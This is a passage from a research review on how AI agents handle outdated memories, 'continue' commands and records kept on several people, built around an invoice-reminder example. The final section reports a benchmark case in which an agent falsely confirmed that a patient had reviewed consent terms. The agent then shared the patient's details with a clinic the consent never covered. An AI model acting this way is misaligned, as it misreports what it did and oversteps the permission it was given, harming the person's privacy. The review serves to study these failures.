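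So people can correctly follow an instruction based on the speaker's outdated view nearly every time, provided they know exactly what has changed and that the speaker missed it. An agent is in this position when it has just seen Alder's payment in the ledger and a user who hasn't seen it writes "remind all three". In the original case, the agent's own view is the outdated one, and it has no indication of this.

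### Memory for who knows what

A speaker has to remember what a partner knows in order to take it into account. Clark and Marshall proposed in 1981 that people keep a "reference diary", a log of events that records who was present. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, doubt that anyone could keep one. It is unclear whether a birthday party should have one entry or a separate entry for the opening of each gift, and two guests may have shared some of those moments but not others. In a conversation among five people, each person would have to note which of the others had heard and understood every remark.

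Horton and Gerrig suggest that a partner acts as a cue that brings associated memories to mind, as a place or a smell might. People then remember well what they share with each partner when the associations are distinct, and confuse partners when the associations overlap. They allow for exceptions, such as secrets, where people probably do store who is supposed to know.

*The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production* (2005) tested the idea. "Audience design" means fitting one's words to a particular listener. In each of 24 groups of three, a director described pictures of animals to one matcher for four rounds and then to another for four more. For half the directors, the two matchers got different categories, so one might get all the birds and dogs and the other all the fish and frogs. For the other half, each matcher got two animals of every kind. Each director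 then described all 16 pictures to each matcher in turn.

A considerate director should add detail for a picture that the current matcher hasn't dealt with before. To measure this, Horton and Gerrig counted how often directors worked new information into the beginning or middle of an earlier description:

| What each matcher saw at first | Pictures new to this matcher | Pictures this matcher knew | Difference |
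|---|---|---|---|
| Separate categories | 57% | 35% | 22 points |
| Some of every category | 44% | 36% | 8 points |

Directors in both groups adjusted their descriptions, but much less when the categories overlapped. Both groups took about 2.3 seconds on average to begin a description, so directors with overlapping categories didn't make up for the harder memory task by thinking longer. Horton and Gerrig suspect that directors could have worked out which pictures each matcher knew by going through them one by one, but had little reason to because the matcher could always ask.

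The reminders resemble the overlapping condition, since all three customers have invoices, due dates and late fees. A program can label every entry with a customer's name with far less effort than a person can, so the objection to a diary is weaker for software. But an agent that searches its notes for "late fee waiver" and takes the closest match is using a search term that fits Alder and Cedar equally well.

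Work on amnesia separates the kinds of memory involved. Melissa Duff and colleagues gave a version of the tangram task to people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form new memories of events. Each patient worked with a familiar partner. In 2006 the researchers reported that the patients developed short labels for the figures over repeated trials, much as healthy people do, despite severe difficulty remembering recent events.

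Healthy speakers switch from "a person who's ice skating" to "the ice skater" once the pair has settled on a description, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs saw this from the second trial onwards. In a 2011 study, Duff and colleagues found that patients with amnesia used "the" much less consistently, even for figures they had already discussed. The patients retained the label but did not reliably mark it as shared. In 2017, Yoon, Duff and Brown-Schmidt reported that people with amnesia could nevertheless learn what a partner did and didn't know, and use that knowledge.

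These findings complicate Horton and Gerrig's account, which relies on ordinary memories of events, because at least some of the adaptation to a partner must come from another kind of learning. Software can also use a phrase without having a record of what it meant, though for quite different reasons. If a handoff summary keeps the phrase "Birch arrangement" but drops the messages that defined it, the next instance can use the phrase fluently even though it has no information about what people agreed to.

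### Several listeners at once

In these tasks a speaker addressed one listener at a time. Yoon and Brown-Schmidt found in *Aim Low* (2018) that a speaker addressing two listeners tends to design the message for the one who knows less. In *Audience Design in Multiparty Conversation* (2019), they found that speakers addressing three or four listeners instead drew on the group's combined knowledge and balanced its members' needs.

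Aiming low in an email to several customers would mean spelling out the payment terms for everyone. That is sensible when the only drawback is a longer message, but it is a poor rule if the explanation includes Cedar's waived fee, which the other customers should not know about.

### The same games played by language models

Researchers have also run these games on language models. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) sets out a simulated version in which one model is the speaker and another the listener:

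$$\text{speaker: } S_\theta(u \mid C, T, c) \qquad \text{listener: } L_\phi(l \mid C, T, u)$$

$C$ is the set of images, $c$ the target, $u$ the speaker's description and $l$ the listener's guess. $T$ is the list of the pair's earlier trials, including each target, description and guess. The pair succeeds when $l = c$. Both models receive $T$ in full, so a missing record can't explain any failure to shorten the descriptions.

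According to *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models that can process images struggled to become more concise as speakers in Hua and Artzi's 2024 tests, but came close to human performance as listeners. Further training on ordinary human conversations made models significantly better at forming conventions, even though the training didn't include the game used to test them. An agent told to "continue" is in the listener's role, where the models in the 2024 tests did well.

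*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs on a tangram game with 20 pieces. The interface kept the entire conversation, including images, for the agents. Humans identified the target in 99.8% of rounds and the agents in 95%. Late in a session, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. The agents' turns averaged 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people.

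Human partners and agent partners both reused each other's words, but any two speakers describing the same shape will share some vocabulary. Wang and colleagues therefore built artificial pairs by matching rounds from different real pairs that had described the same shape at a similar stage. Among humans, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs, so there was no sign that their wording depended on the particular partner.

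With figures that close to 100%, a small partner effect would be hard to detect, and long turns make some overlap almost inevitable. A second measure, which tracked how much shared wording each pair produced over time, showed a modest difference between real and artificial pairs of agents. The agents also had less chance to adapt. A session ended as soon as one of them revealed the label that identified the target, so each shape came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. The task didn't reward brevity for agents or people, but people shortened their descriptions anyway. The experiment used only one model, from August 2025.

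Long descriptions can help users notice an agent's errors. A user has more chance of spotting a mistake in "the March invoice for £400, due on the 14th" than in "the usual". The result is more worrying for tests, because an agent can succeed at a shared task and sound well attuned to its partner without relying much on their history.

### What naming games leave out

Most of these sessions lasted 15 minutes to an hour, and the players only identified pictures. Except for Barr and colleagues' changing symbols, the experiments test memory for what two people said to each other and hardly address facts that change while nobody is talking. A name for a tangram stays correct until the pair changes it, whereas "overdue" can become false because of a bank transfer that neither the user nor the agent has seen.

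The players also wanted the same outcome, needed no permission to move a candle, and usually discovered a wrong choice at once. A customer, by contrast, may benefit from remembering a longer extension than the business granted, and may not answer a mistaken email for weeks. The experiments show that people lose track of who knows what even over short periods and with willing partners, but they don't measure how often a bookkeeper, human or AI, would make mistakes when told to "keep doing that" with a three-week-old file.

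## Benchmarks of outdated memory and the memory designs tested on them

Several benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) for language models focus on facts that change while nobody is talking, which the naming games left out. Most give a model a long invented history in which one fact replaces another, then check which fact its answers rely on. None of them uses the command "continue". Some test facts about the user and others test facts about public figures or invented cases, but none is built around a user's dealings with several customers. The benchmarks also give the model access to the new fact, whereas the agent in the original case had not been told about Alder's payment.

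### Facts that expire without anyone saying so

People seldom announce that something they said earlier is no longer true. Someone who once told an assistant about cycling to work may mention months later that they broke a leg playing basketball, and say nothing about the bike. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict and tested language models on 400 examples. Write $v_o(a)$ for the belief that an old remark supports about some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they commute. A new remark $m_n$ conflicts with it implicitly if

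$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a)$$

and no remark since the old one has said outright that the belief is out of date. The formula means that $m_n$, together with general knowledge $K$, implies that the belief is false.

In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when the broken leg casts doubt on the commute. Alder's payment would produce both, because it would contradict the entry "overdue" and remove the reason for any separate note to remind Alder every Friday.

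Language models wrote the remarks and built a conversation around each, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. Chao and colleagues then placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each scenario:

- a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?";
- a false-premise question, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
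- an unprompted request, such as one for a commute plan for the week, which mentions neither the old fact nor the new one.

Another model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. The last four rows are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Overall | Asked directly: direct conflict | Asked directly: propagated | False premise: direct conflict | False premise: propagated | Unprompted: direct conflict | Unprompted: propagated |
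|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 22.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
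| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| CUPMEM | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

The other models, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall. Gemini-3.1-pro scored highest among the models without a memory system, at 55.2%. Given the same history each time, it recognised 92% of direct conflicts when asked about them directly, but got only 30% right when the question assumed the old fact. The same change in wording lowered its score on propagated conflicts from 69% to 14%.

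This fall matters because continuation commands also depend on an earlier state still holding. "Keep reminding Alder" makes sense only if Alder still owes something, just as a maintenance plan for daily riding makes sense only if the user still rides. But STALE doesn't test that wording. Its false-premise questions state the outdated fact and refer to "the user" in the third person, whereas a continuation command comes from the user and leaves the fact unstated. In that respect it resembles the unprompted requests, on which Gemini-3.1-pro scored 71% and 55%. Even if the higher rate carried over, an agent with every payment on file would wrongly send reminders to more than a quarter of the customers who had paid.

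Some of the low scores may reflect a habit of doing what the question asks, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that such habits affect the results. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot. This is meant to show that the user has moved, but they might only be travelling.

The models in the table all date from March 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the propagated conflicts on three other models, Gemini-3-flash, Qwen3.5-122B and DeepSeek-v4-flash, but they changed the task, so their scores are not comparable with those above. In their version, an agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared plans, and the agent comes back. The agent scored 6% to 8% when it got back everything it had saved on leaving, and 9%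 to 16% when it started again with an empty memory. The best of the other existing methods they ran on all three models reached 70% with Gemini, 30% with Qwen and 27% with DeepSeek.

The paper's own system, TRACE, compares what the agent saved with a log of what changed while it was away. It first scans broadly for changes that might undermine a saved item, then checks whether each one does. TRACE raised the scores to 89%, 52% and 54%. Reopening an old session with Claude Code's "continue" option resembles the policy that scored worst here, although a coding agent can at least reread its files.

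Chao and colleagues also examined why LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in their test, still failed so often. When new information arrives, LightMem recalls similar entries and checks whether they need updating. It recalled the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for update, so the old entries stayed in the store alongside the new ones. For the direct and false-premise questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. Even when it retrieved that evidence, 99% of the answers to false-premise questions and 78.6% of the answers to unprompted requests were wrong. An agent that failed this way would email Alder even though it had the record of Alder's payment.

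### What an old fact does beside a new one

Models can give an outdated answer even when the prompt includes the current fact and explains how to identify it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 74 questions, each accompanied by four numbered statements. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models answered every question correctly when given the current fact and three unrelated statements. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All of the two models' 50 errors gave the outdated answer.

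The "outdated" facts in this test were often true in the real world, and the "current" ones were invented. For example, one update replaced Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have preferred the outdated facts because they had learned them in training. No model has learned about Alder's invoice in training, so the results may not apply to that case.

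*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. Without notes, the two models tested answered only 9% and 24% of the questions correctly. Murshed then compared two memory policies that returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. One policy had overwritten the older versions, while the other kept them and returned them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the older versions had been overwritten, but only 32.7% when they were returned. GLM-4.6 fell from 97.9% to 68.4%.

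Murshed remedied the problem with a small addition, showing the models the year of each statement. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% under both policies, and GLM-4.6 scored about 96% or 97%. This supports OpenAI's advice to include timestamps in summaries, but the years in the test were reliable. If an agent rewrites its notes every week and dates each one to the day of the rewrite, a three-week-old note saying "overdue" could look newer than the payment.

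*Fortunate Recall*, a 2026 paper on another memory system, gives a simple way to estimate what such contamination costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in which a system retrieves harmful stale text, $p_0$ the success rate without such text and $p_1$ the rate with it. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\pi)\,p_0 + \pi\,p_1.$$

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports $p_0 = 0.758$ and $p_1 = 0.060$. For Mem0, with $\pi = 0.27$, the formula gives a success rate of about 57%, and cutting $\pi$ to 0.08 would raise it to about 70%. The calculation assumes $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the same for every system. It would overstate the benefit of lowering $\pi$ if the questions where stale text appears are also harder for other reasons.

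### Alder's payment in four kinds of memory

Suppose the bank now sends the agent a notice, "Payment received, invoice 1042", and the agent saves it. The agent already has one note listing Alder's invoice 1042 as overdue and another with an instruction to remind Alder every Friday. The user then writes "Keep doing that". The design of the agent's memory store partly determines what it does next.

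The simplest design retrieves notes by similarity. The store turns each note and the query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. "Keep doing that" contains nothing about invoices, so the agent first has to write a better query, perhaps "Alder overdue invoice". The old note matches that almost word for word, while the bank's notice doesn't mention Alder. Murshed's test was easier because both versions of a fact named its subject, but the store still put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Choosing the newer of the two closest matches raised the share of correct first results from 46% to 93%. That would help with Alder only if the bank's notice was one of the two.

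A store can instead overwrite an old note when a newer one covers the same fact. This may be enough for simple updates. In *TEPA* (2026), a store that replaced earlier values with the latest one scored 89% on a benchmark of conflicting facts, the same as a more elaborate system for revoking memories. A store that only added notes scored 58%.

But the store must match notes that are about the same fact. One of Murshed's versions looked for the subject's full name. It returned the current fact first 97% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Such variants are common in business records, where Alder might appear as "Alder", "Alder Ltd" or just an invoice number. Methods that identified the subject behind a short name, in both the question and the notes, did much better, reaching 83% without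 a list of aliases.

Some products leave the decision to a language model. In Mem0's design, a model compares each incoming fact with the stored ones and decides whether to add, update or delete. Murshed found this step in an older release of Mem0 but not in a newer one. In the newer release, 62% of stored memories carried the identifier of a statement about a different subject. That would be large-scale misattribution, but a smaller check of the same release found no such errors, and Murshed has no explanation for the difference.

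Letting a model edit the store can also destroy good records. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With a larger model, it gave the best results of the four systems in that comparison, which covered only 150 facts. With a smaller one, it deleted facts about subjects that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and the system returned no version of 13% of the test facts. Under that design, a model processing news of Alder's payment could delete the note that Cedar still owes money.

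#### Facts with start and end dates

Zep stores facts as links in a graph and records when each link is valid. The graph might contain a link showing that Alder owes invoice 1042, valid from the due date. When the bank's notice arrives, the system has to connect the invoice number with Alder and detect that the two facts conflict. It then gives the old link an end date but doesn't delete it, so the agent can still find out that Alder was once overdue.

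Ending a link helps only if the search takes the date into account. Murshed tested Graphiti, which uses this design, and found that it correctly ended 157 of 179 replaced facts. But its default search ignored whether a link had ended, and returned the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed made the search prefer valid links, the figure rose to 83%. With the default settings, Alder's debt could be marked as over in the graph and the agent could still read it first.

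In STALE, where no remark openly contradicts another, Zep scored 6.0%, slightly below the 8.7% that GPT-4o-mini scored when given the conversations themselves. Zep might do better with Alder than that score suggests, because a notice that an invoice has been paid is a fairly plain contradiction, though a remark by Alder's owner that "we're all square now" would be harder.

#### Deciding what is still true when news arrives

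LightMem's trouble was that it stored new evidence without retiring the old. CUPMEM, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, settles the status of old entries as soon as new information arrives. It works in three steps:

1. It extracts possible changes from the new conversation and looks up the entries they might affect. These include entries in the same category, entries in related categories, and a few others from anywhere in the store.
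2. A model decides for each old entry whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown.
3. When a question comes in, the answering model relies only on active entries. Stale ones serve as history, and if the question assumes something stale, the system blocks the assumption.

In the Alder example, the bank's notice should lead CUPMEM to replace "overdue" with "paid". CUPMEM also searches related categories, so it may find the Friday reminder and mark that as stale too. When the user writes "Keep doing that", the agent would then have no active entry for chasing Alder.

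CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On false-premise questions, where GPT-4o-mini alone had scored zero, it reached 78% for direct conflicts and 75% for propagated ones. The gains were smaller on unprompted requests, where it reached 32% and 43%, below Gemini-3.1-pro without any memory system. This weakness matters for an agent told to continue, because nobody will ask it whether Alder still owes money.

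The base model may explain part of that weakness. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on a subset of their returning-agent version of STALE, it got 75% of the unprompted requests right, but it used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. A more basic limitation is that CUPMEM sorts everything into fixed categories, which its designers chose for facts about a user's life. Invoices, payment plans and late fees would need new categories.

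#### Following the consequences

PACMI, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe, records explicitly which memories depend on which. In Alder's case the chain might be

$$\text{1042 is overdue} \xrightarrow{\text{supports}} \text{Alder needs chasing} \xrightarrow{\text{used by}} \text{email Alder on Friday}.$$

A model first compares the bank's notice with the stored memories and finds that the notice updates "1042 is overdue", which becomes superseded. The system then follows the arrows, so "Alder needs chasing" becomes a memory that needs verification and the plan to email Alder on Friday becomes historical only. Notes about Birch and Cedar stay active, even if their wording is similar, because no arrow leads to them from Alder's invoice. Before the system answers, a premise checker compares the user's request with the superseded facts and warns the answering model if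 the request relies on one.

On a test of 300 questions across 100 cases, PACMI made 3 errors and the next-best method made 29. Removing the premise checker raised errors on the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact from 3 to 50. Switching off the part that follows the arrows raised total errors only from 3 to 11, which was not a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.0574$). Each case had just six old memories, so the answering model usually received the new fact anyway.

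Wang and colleagues specified the dependencies by hand, and every case had the same chain of three. A real agent would have to infer that the Friday email depends on invoice 1042. "Keep doing that" is also a harder test for the premise checker than their questions, which assumed an outdated value directly.

Following consequences can go too far and discard conclusions that still have other support. If Alder has a second unpaid invoice, there is still a reason to chase Alder after the first is paid. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) includes this problem in a benchmark of invented criminal, medical and financial case files. Models must say which conclusions no longer hold when a piece of evidence fails, and which have other support. Across all the benchmark's tasks, no system that worked from the written files got more than 22.4% of the answers fully right. A control that received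 the dependencies directly, instead of the written files, reached 54.6%. PACMI's hand-made arrows therefore remove only part of the difficulty, at least in files as long and tangled as these.

### Keeping old records without acting on them

Overwriting "overdue" with "paid" erases history that the agent may need, even when the update is correct. An agent told to continue needs to know how many reminders each customer has had. If Alder later disputes a late fee, the agent will also need to know how long the invoice was overdue. In Wang and colleagues' test, a method that let a model rewrite old memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps the original text, answered all of them correctly.

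Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, separate what an agent stores from what it uses. Their system, RD-Forget, keeps the whole history and selects a small part of it for each question. It uses only current facts for questions about the present but can bring back replaced facts for questions about the past. In one set of tests, leaving replaced facts active cut accuracy on questions about updated knowledge from 94% to 60%.

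This design uses the question to decide what to select. When Li and Li hid the question from the model that made the selection, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. An agent told to "keep doing that" is in nearly the same position, because the command doesn't say which customers or facts matter. The agent also needs both kinds of information at once, since it has to know that Cedar has had three reminders and still hasn't paid. It could get around this by first listing the questions the command raises and then looking up each one.

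### Values that change several times

STALE changes one fact once, whereas *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 234 scenarios about research projects, shopping and personal finance in which values change, exceptions lapse and some figures depend on others. Every change and dependency is explicit, so the models don't have to infer that anything has happened. The scoring separates answers that match the current state, answers that match an outdated one, and other errors.

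Even with the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer to 15% of questions and the outdated one to 64%. The best existing memory system raised its score to 20%. StateMem, which Fan and colleagues designed to mark replaced facts and flag whatever depends on them, reached 36%. Because they built the scenarios to make simple shortcuts, such as trusting the most frequent value, fail, these are not failure rates for ordinary conversation. LightMem scored below 2%, although it had beaten the other existing systems in STALE, so a good result on one benchmark does not reliably predict the result on another.

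Flagging dependent facts also did some harm. The benchmark includes scenarios in which the old answer is still right and the risk is abandoning it too readily. In the longer scenarios of this type, flagging lowered StateMem's accuracy by 12.5 points, and StateMem's overall score with DeepSeek was slightly higher without it. An agent too suspicious of its records would make the same mistake and stop chasing Cedar.

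Fan and colleagues found an improvement that requires no new memory store. Before answering, the model lists each relevant value in order, with every revision and the current figure, in at most 250 words. In tests on 60 scenarios, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six memory and retrieval systems. A control prompt of similar length, which asked only for relevant information, accounted for part of the gain, but 15 to 32 points came from laying out the sequence of changes. For the reminders, the agent would write out each customer's status and when it last changed before sending anything. That amounts to asking itself STALE's direct question, the kind Gemini-3.1-pro usually answered correctly. If the list shows an old date, the agent still has to decide whether to look up the current status or ask the user.

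### Requests that rely on earlier sessions

The tests so far mostly require agents to answer questions. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has them carry out tasks for simulated users, with 66 tools for deliveries, in-store purchases and travel. The requests leave out preferences that the agent must work out from earlier conversations and from records of what the user browsed, ordered and reviewed. For example, a user with a stomach condition might order dinner without mentioning that it shouldn't be spicy. Some preferences appear, lapse or change between tasks.

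The agents received the full history, kept their own notes, or retrieved parts of the history by search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning, completed 46% of tasks on average with the full history, 43% with its own notes and 42% with search. With the full history, it succeeded on all four attempts at only 27% of tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, did better with its own notes (27% of tasks) than with the full history (21%).

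This is closer to a continuation command than a quiz about remembered facts, since the agent has to fill in part of the instruction and then act on it. But the missing part is the user's taste. The benchmark does not mainly measure whether the agent knows how far a task had got or whether it still has permission to continue.

An agent and a user also build up ways of working together. A user may have told the agent to show every first reminder to the bookkeeper before sending it, and the request "Do the same for Birch" relies on the agent remembering that instruction. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of memory. It covers the agent's role and limits with the user, the procedures they have settled on, the rules the agent has learned from the user's feedback, and ordinary facts about the user. Its 3,065 invented histories contain about 51,000 conversations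 and 61,000 questions.

Tao and colleagues tested 20 models. Given the right memories, each model answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. In a second test, where the models had to build, update and search their own memory, open-weight models averaged 48% and closed-weight models 57%. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 96% to 70%, and Kimi-K3, which did best on this second test, fell from 95% to 75%. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 86.5% of a sample.

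The models mainly failed by storing too little and deleting the wrong things, both of which leave records missing. The open-weight models captured only 15% of the memories marked for storage in human-checked annotations. When Tao and colleagues gave models a correct memory and asked them to update it, about 80% of the deletions were mistakes.

DyadMem follows only the relationship between an agent and its user, so it has no equivalent of Alder's separate history with the business. Its results by type of memory are still relevant to the reminders. On a measure that combines how much a model stores and how accurately, models averaged about 50% for the agent's role and working procedures, 25% for facts and 16% for particular events. If the same pattern held for customers, an agent would be more likely to remember how the user wants reminders sent than to remember that Cedar's late fee was waived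 in the second week.

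## Simulations in which an agent deals with several people

"Do the same for the others" is a single instruction, but an agent that follows it relies on a separate record for each person it contacts. Suppose the business has 20 customers with overdue invoices, and each customer's record has a 5% chance of being out of date, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one record is wrong is

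$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If an out-of-date record always leads to a wrong email, a command that would be safe for most customers individually will usually produce at least one mistake across the group. To reduce the chance of any mistake to 5%, the business would need each record to have at most a 0.26% chance of being out of date, or about 1 in 390.

Errors in real records are seldom independent. A payment posted to the wrong account makes two records wrong, because the payer still looks overdue and someone else looks paid up. If all errors were swaps within ten fixed pairs of customers, each with a 5% chance of a swap, the chance of any error would fall to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, but every error would affect two customers. If all 20 records came from one nightly bank import that fails 5% of the time, the chance would be only 5%, but a failure would make all 20 emails wrong.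 Dependence can also make it more likely that a batch contains an error. If exactly one record were always out of date, each customer would still face a 5% risk, but every batch would contain a mistake. The average number of wrong records is one in all of these cases.

What the agent should check depends on the pattern of stale records. After a failed import, comparing any one customer's record with the bank account would probably reveal the problem. If only one record is stale, for an unrelated reason, checking three of 20 customers at random will miss it 85% of the time.

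The 5% is only an illustration. Simulations with several people give some idea of how often agents mix up or misuse such records, though in most of them the agent answers questions rather than taking actions.

### Who said what, and where

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) generates long workplace conversations among several people and then asks questions on behalf of particular participants. The right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" means a piece of text to one team and a login credential to another. Some questions concern decisions the group later reversed.

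Hindsight, the best of the five memory systems tested, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. On questions about changed decisions, no system got more than 27.1% right. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 43.2% overall when it searched the original messages, which was better than four of the five memory systems. The most common failure was not finding the relevant message, which happened on 41% to 79% of the questions that had an answer in the conversation, depending on the system. On 7% to 24% of these questions, models found the message but still answered wrongly. These scores are lower than ordinary questions would produce, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a competent search-based system had failed to answer.

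They blame two assumptions that suit a store with one user. The first is that a person's identity only determines which store a statement belongs in, and is not part of what the statement means. The second is that when two statements conflict, the newer one should overwrite the older. If Alder has promised to pay by the 14th and Birch by the 30th, both statements are true, but a system that treated them as two versions of "the agreed date" would keep only the newer statement. Mem0 instead kept obsolete statements beside new ones, and answered 4.7% of the questions about changed decisions correctly.

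Noticing a contradiction also seems harder in a group. In *H2HMEM*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of giving a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, access to past conversations. When the model had to detect whether a new statement conflicted with earlier ones, the methods scored 30% to 45% for conversations between two people and 11% to 24% for groups. The number of people may not fully explain the difference, because the group sessions were also nearly four times as long. Only 190 of the benchmark's 2,236 questions involved groups.

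A firm may also keep one project's history in several tools. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) simulated 47 software projects with events in Slack (chat), Linear (task tickets) and Git (code). A typical history had 40 events over about five weeks, including conflicting and irrelevant messages. The agent could reach the events only through tool calls, and it received about three questions, one after another.

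GPT-5 answered about 60% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14%. Adding Mem0 or Zep made no significant difference to either. GPT-5 scored slightly lower on follow-up questions, at 57%. About a fifth of the agents' tool calls repeated earlier ones, reopening tickets and messages the agents had already read. Both models date from 2025, and many of the questions concern details of the code, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current agent would follow a customer's history.

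Deshpande and colleagues count repeated reading as waste, which is fair in their setting because they loaded the whole history before the agent started. But when facts can change during a task, agents need to reread their sources, and this measure would discourage that.

### Meeting the same partner again

Agents also have trouble telling apart successive dealings with the same partner. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025), language models played pairs of characters who met 40 times, with new private goals each time. In some meetings, one character had to persuade the other to give to a charity, which was harder if the other had already given to a different one.

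Models given full transcripts of all previous meetings scored lower on achieving goals and behaving believably as the meetings accumulated. They confused current goals with earlier ones, opened conversations by referring to a previous meeting, and sometimes mixed up their own identity with their partner's. An agent with a long file on Cedar might similarly resume last quarter's dispute when the user meant this quarter's reminder.

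Replacing each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words brought GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 back to near-perfect scores. However, the models could handle most of the meetings without knowing about the earlier ones. When Goel and Zhu added five scenarios that did require the history, every model's goal score fell sharply, while human players did as well as before. The models are from 2024 and there were only five such scenarios, but the result suggests that routine work is a poor test of a handoff summary. A summary of the weekly reminders could seem adequate for months, until Alder disputed a late fee and the agent needed to know what the business had said about it in March.

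Researchers have also given negotiating agents a history for each partner. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a seller that bargains repeatedly with the same buyer summarises the buyer's habits from completed negotiations, then simulates how the buyer would respond to possible offers. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) extends repeated negotiation to several parties, one of which may be secretly working against the others. After each game, the agents assess one another and carry those assessments into the next.

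One of the assessment methods is the beta reputation system, which turns feedback into a score. In its standard form, a partner with $r$ good and $s$ bad experiences has an expected reliability of

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

If Alder has paid eight invoices on time and two late, the score is $9/12$, or 0.75. The score may help the business decide whether to offer Alder credit, but it doesn't show whether Alder has paid invoice 1042. An agent told to "continue" needs a record of where matters stand, which a history used to predict a partner's behavior doesn't provide.

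### Consent for one office, used at another

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents in 47 simulated worlds built from real, de-identified cases in which an advocate had helped a patient get care. The agent contacts insurers, clinics and suppliers on the patient's behalf, and software checks whether it has the necessary permission each time it takes a protected action. The paper reports a clear case of an agent applying a permission to the wrong counterparty.

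In one world the patient wants a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid, a public insurance programme. At step 26 of one run, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 asked the patient for permission to contact the primary care office and to sign and fax a consent form to it. The patient agreed. At step 34 the agent ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, although the agent had never mentioned those terms.

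At step 65 the agent asked a wheelchair clinic to book an evaluation. It gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and said the patient had signed a consent form authorising the advocate to coordinate this evaluation. The form covered only the primary care office, and the patient had never authorised contact with the clinic.

There was a signed consent form, but the agent changed one of its terms. A permission specifies who gave it, who may act on it, with whom, for what purpose and until when, and the agent substituted a different office for the "with whom". In the simulation, the patient would have agreed to the agent contacting the clinic if asked, but their consent for one office did not cover the other.

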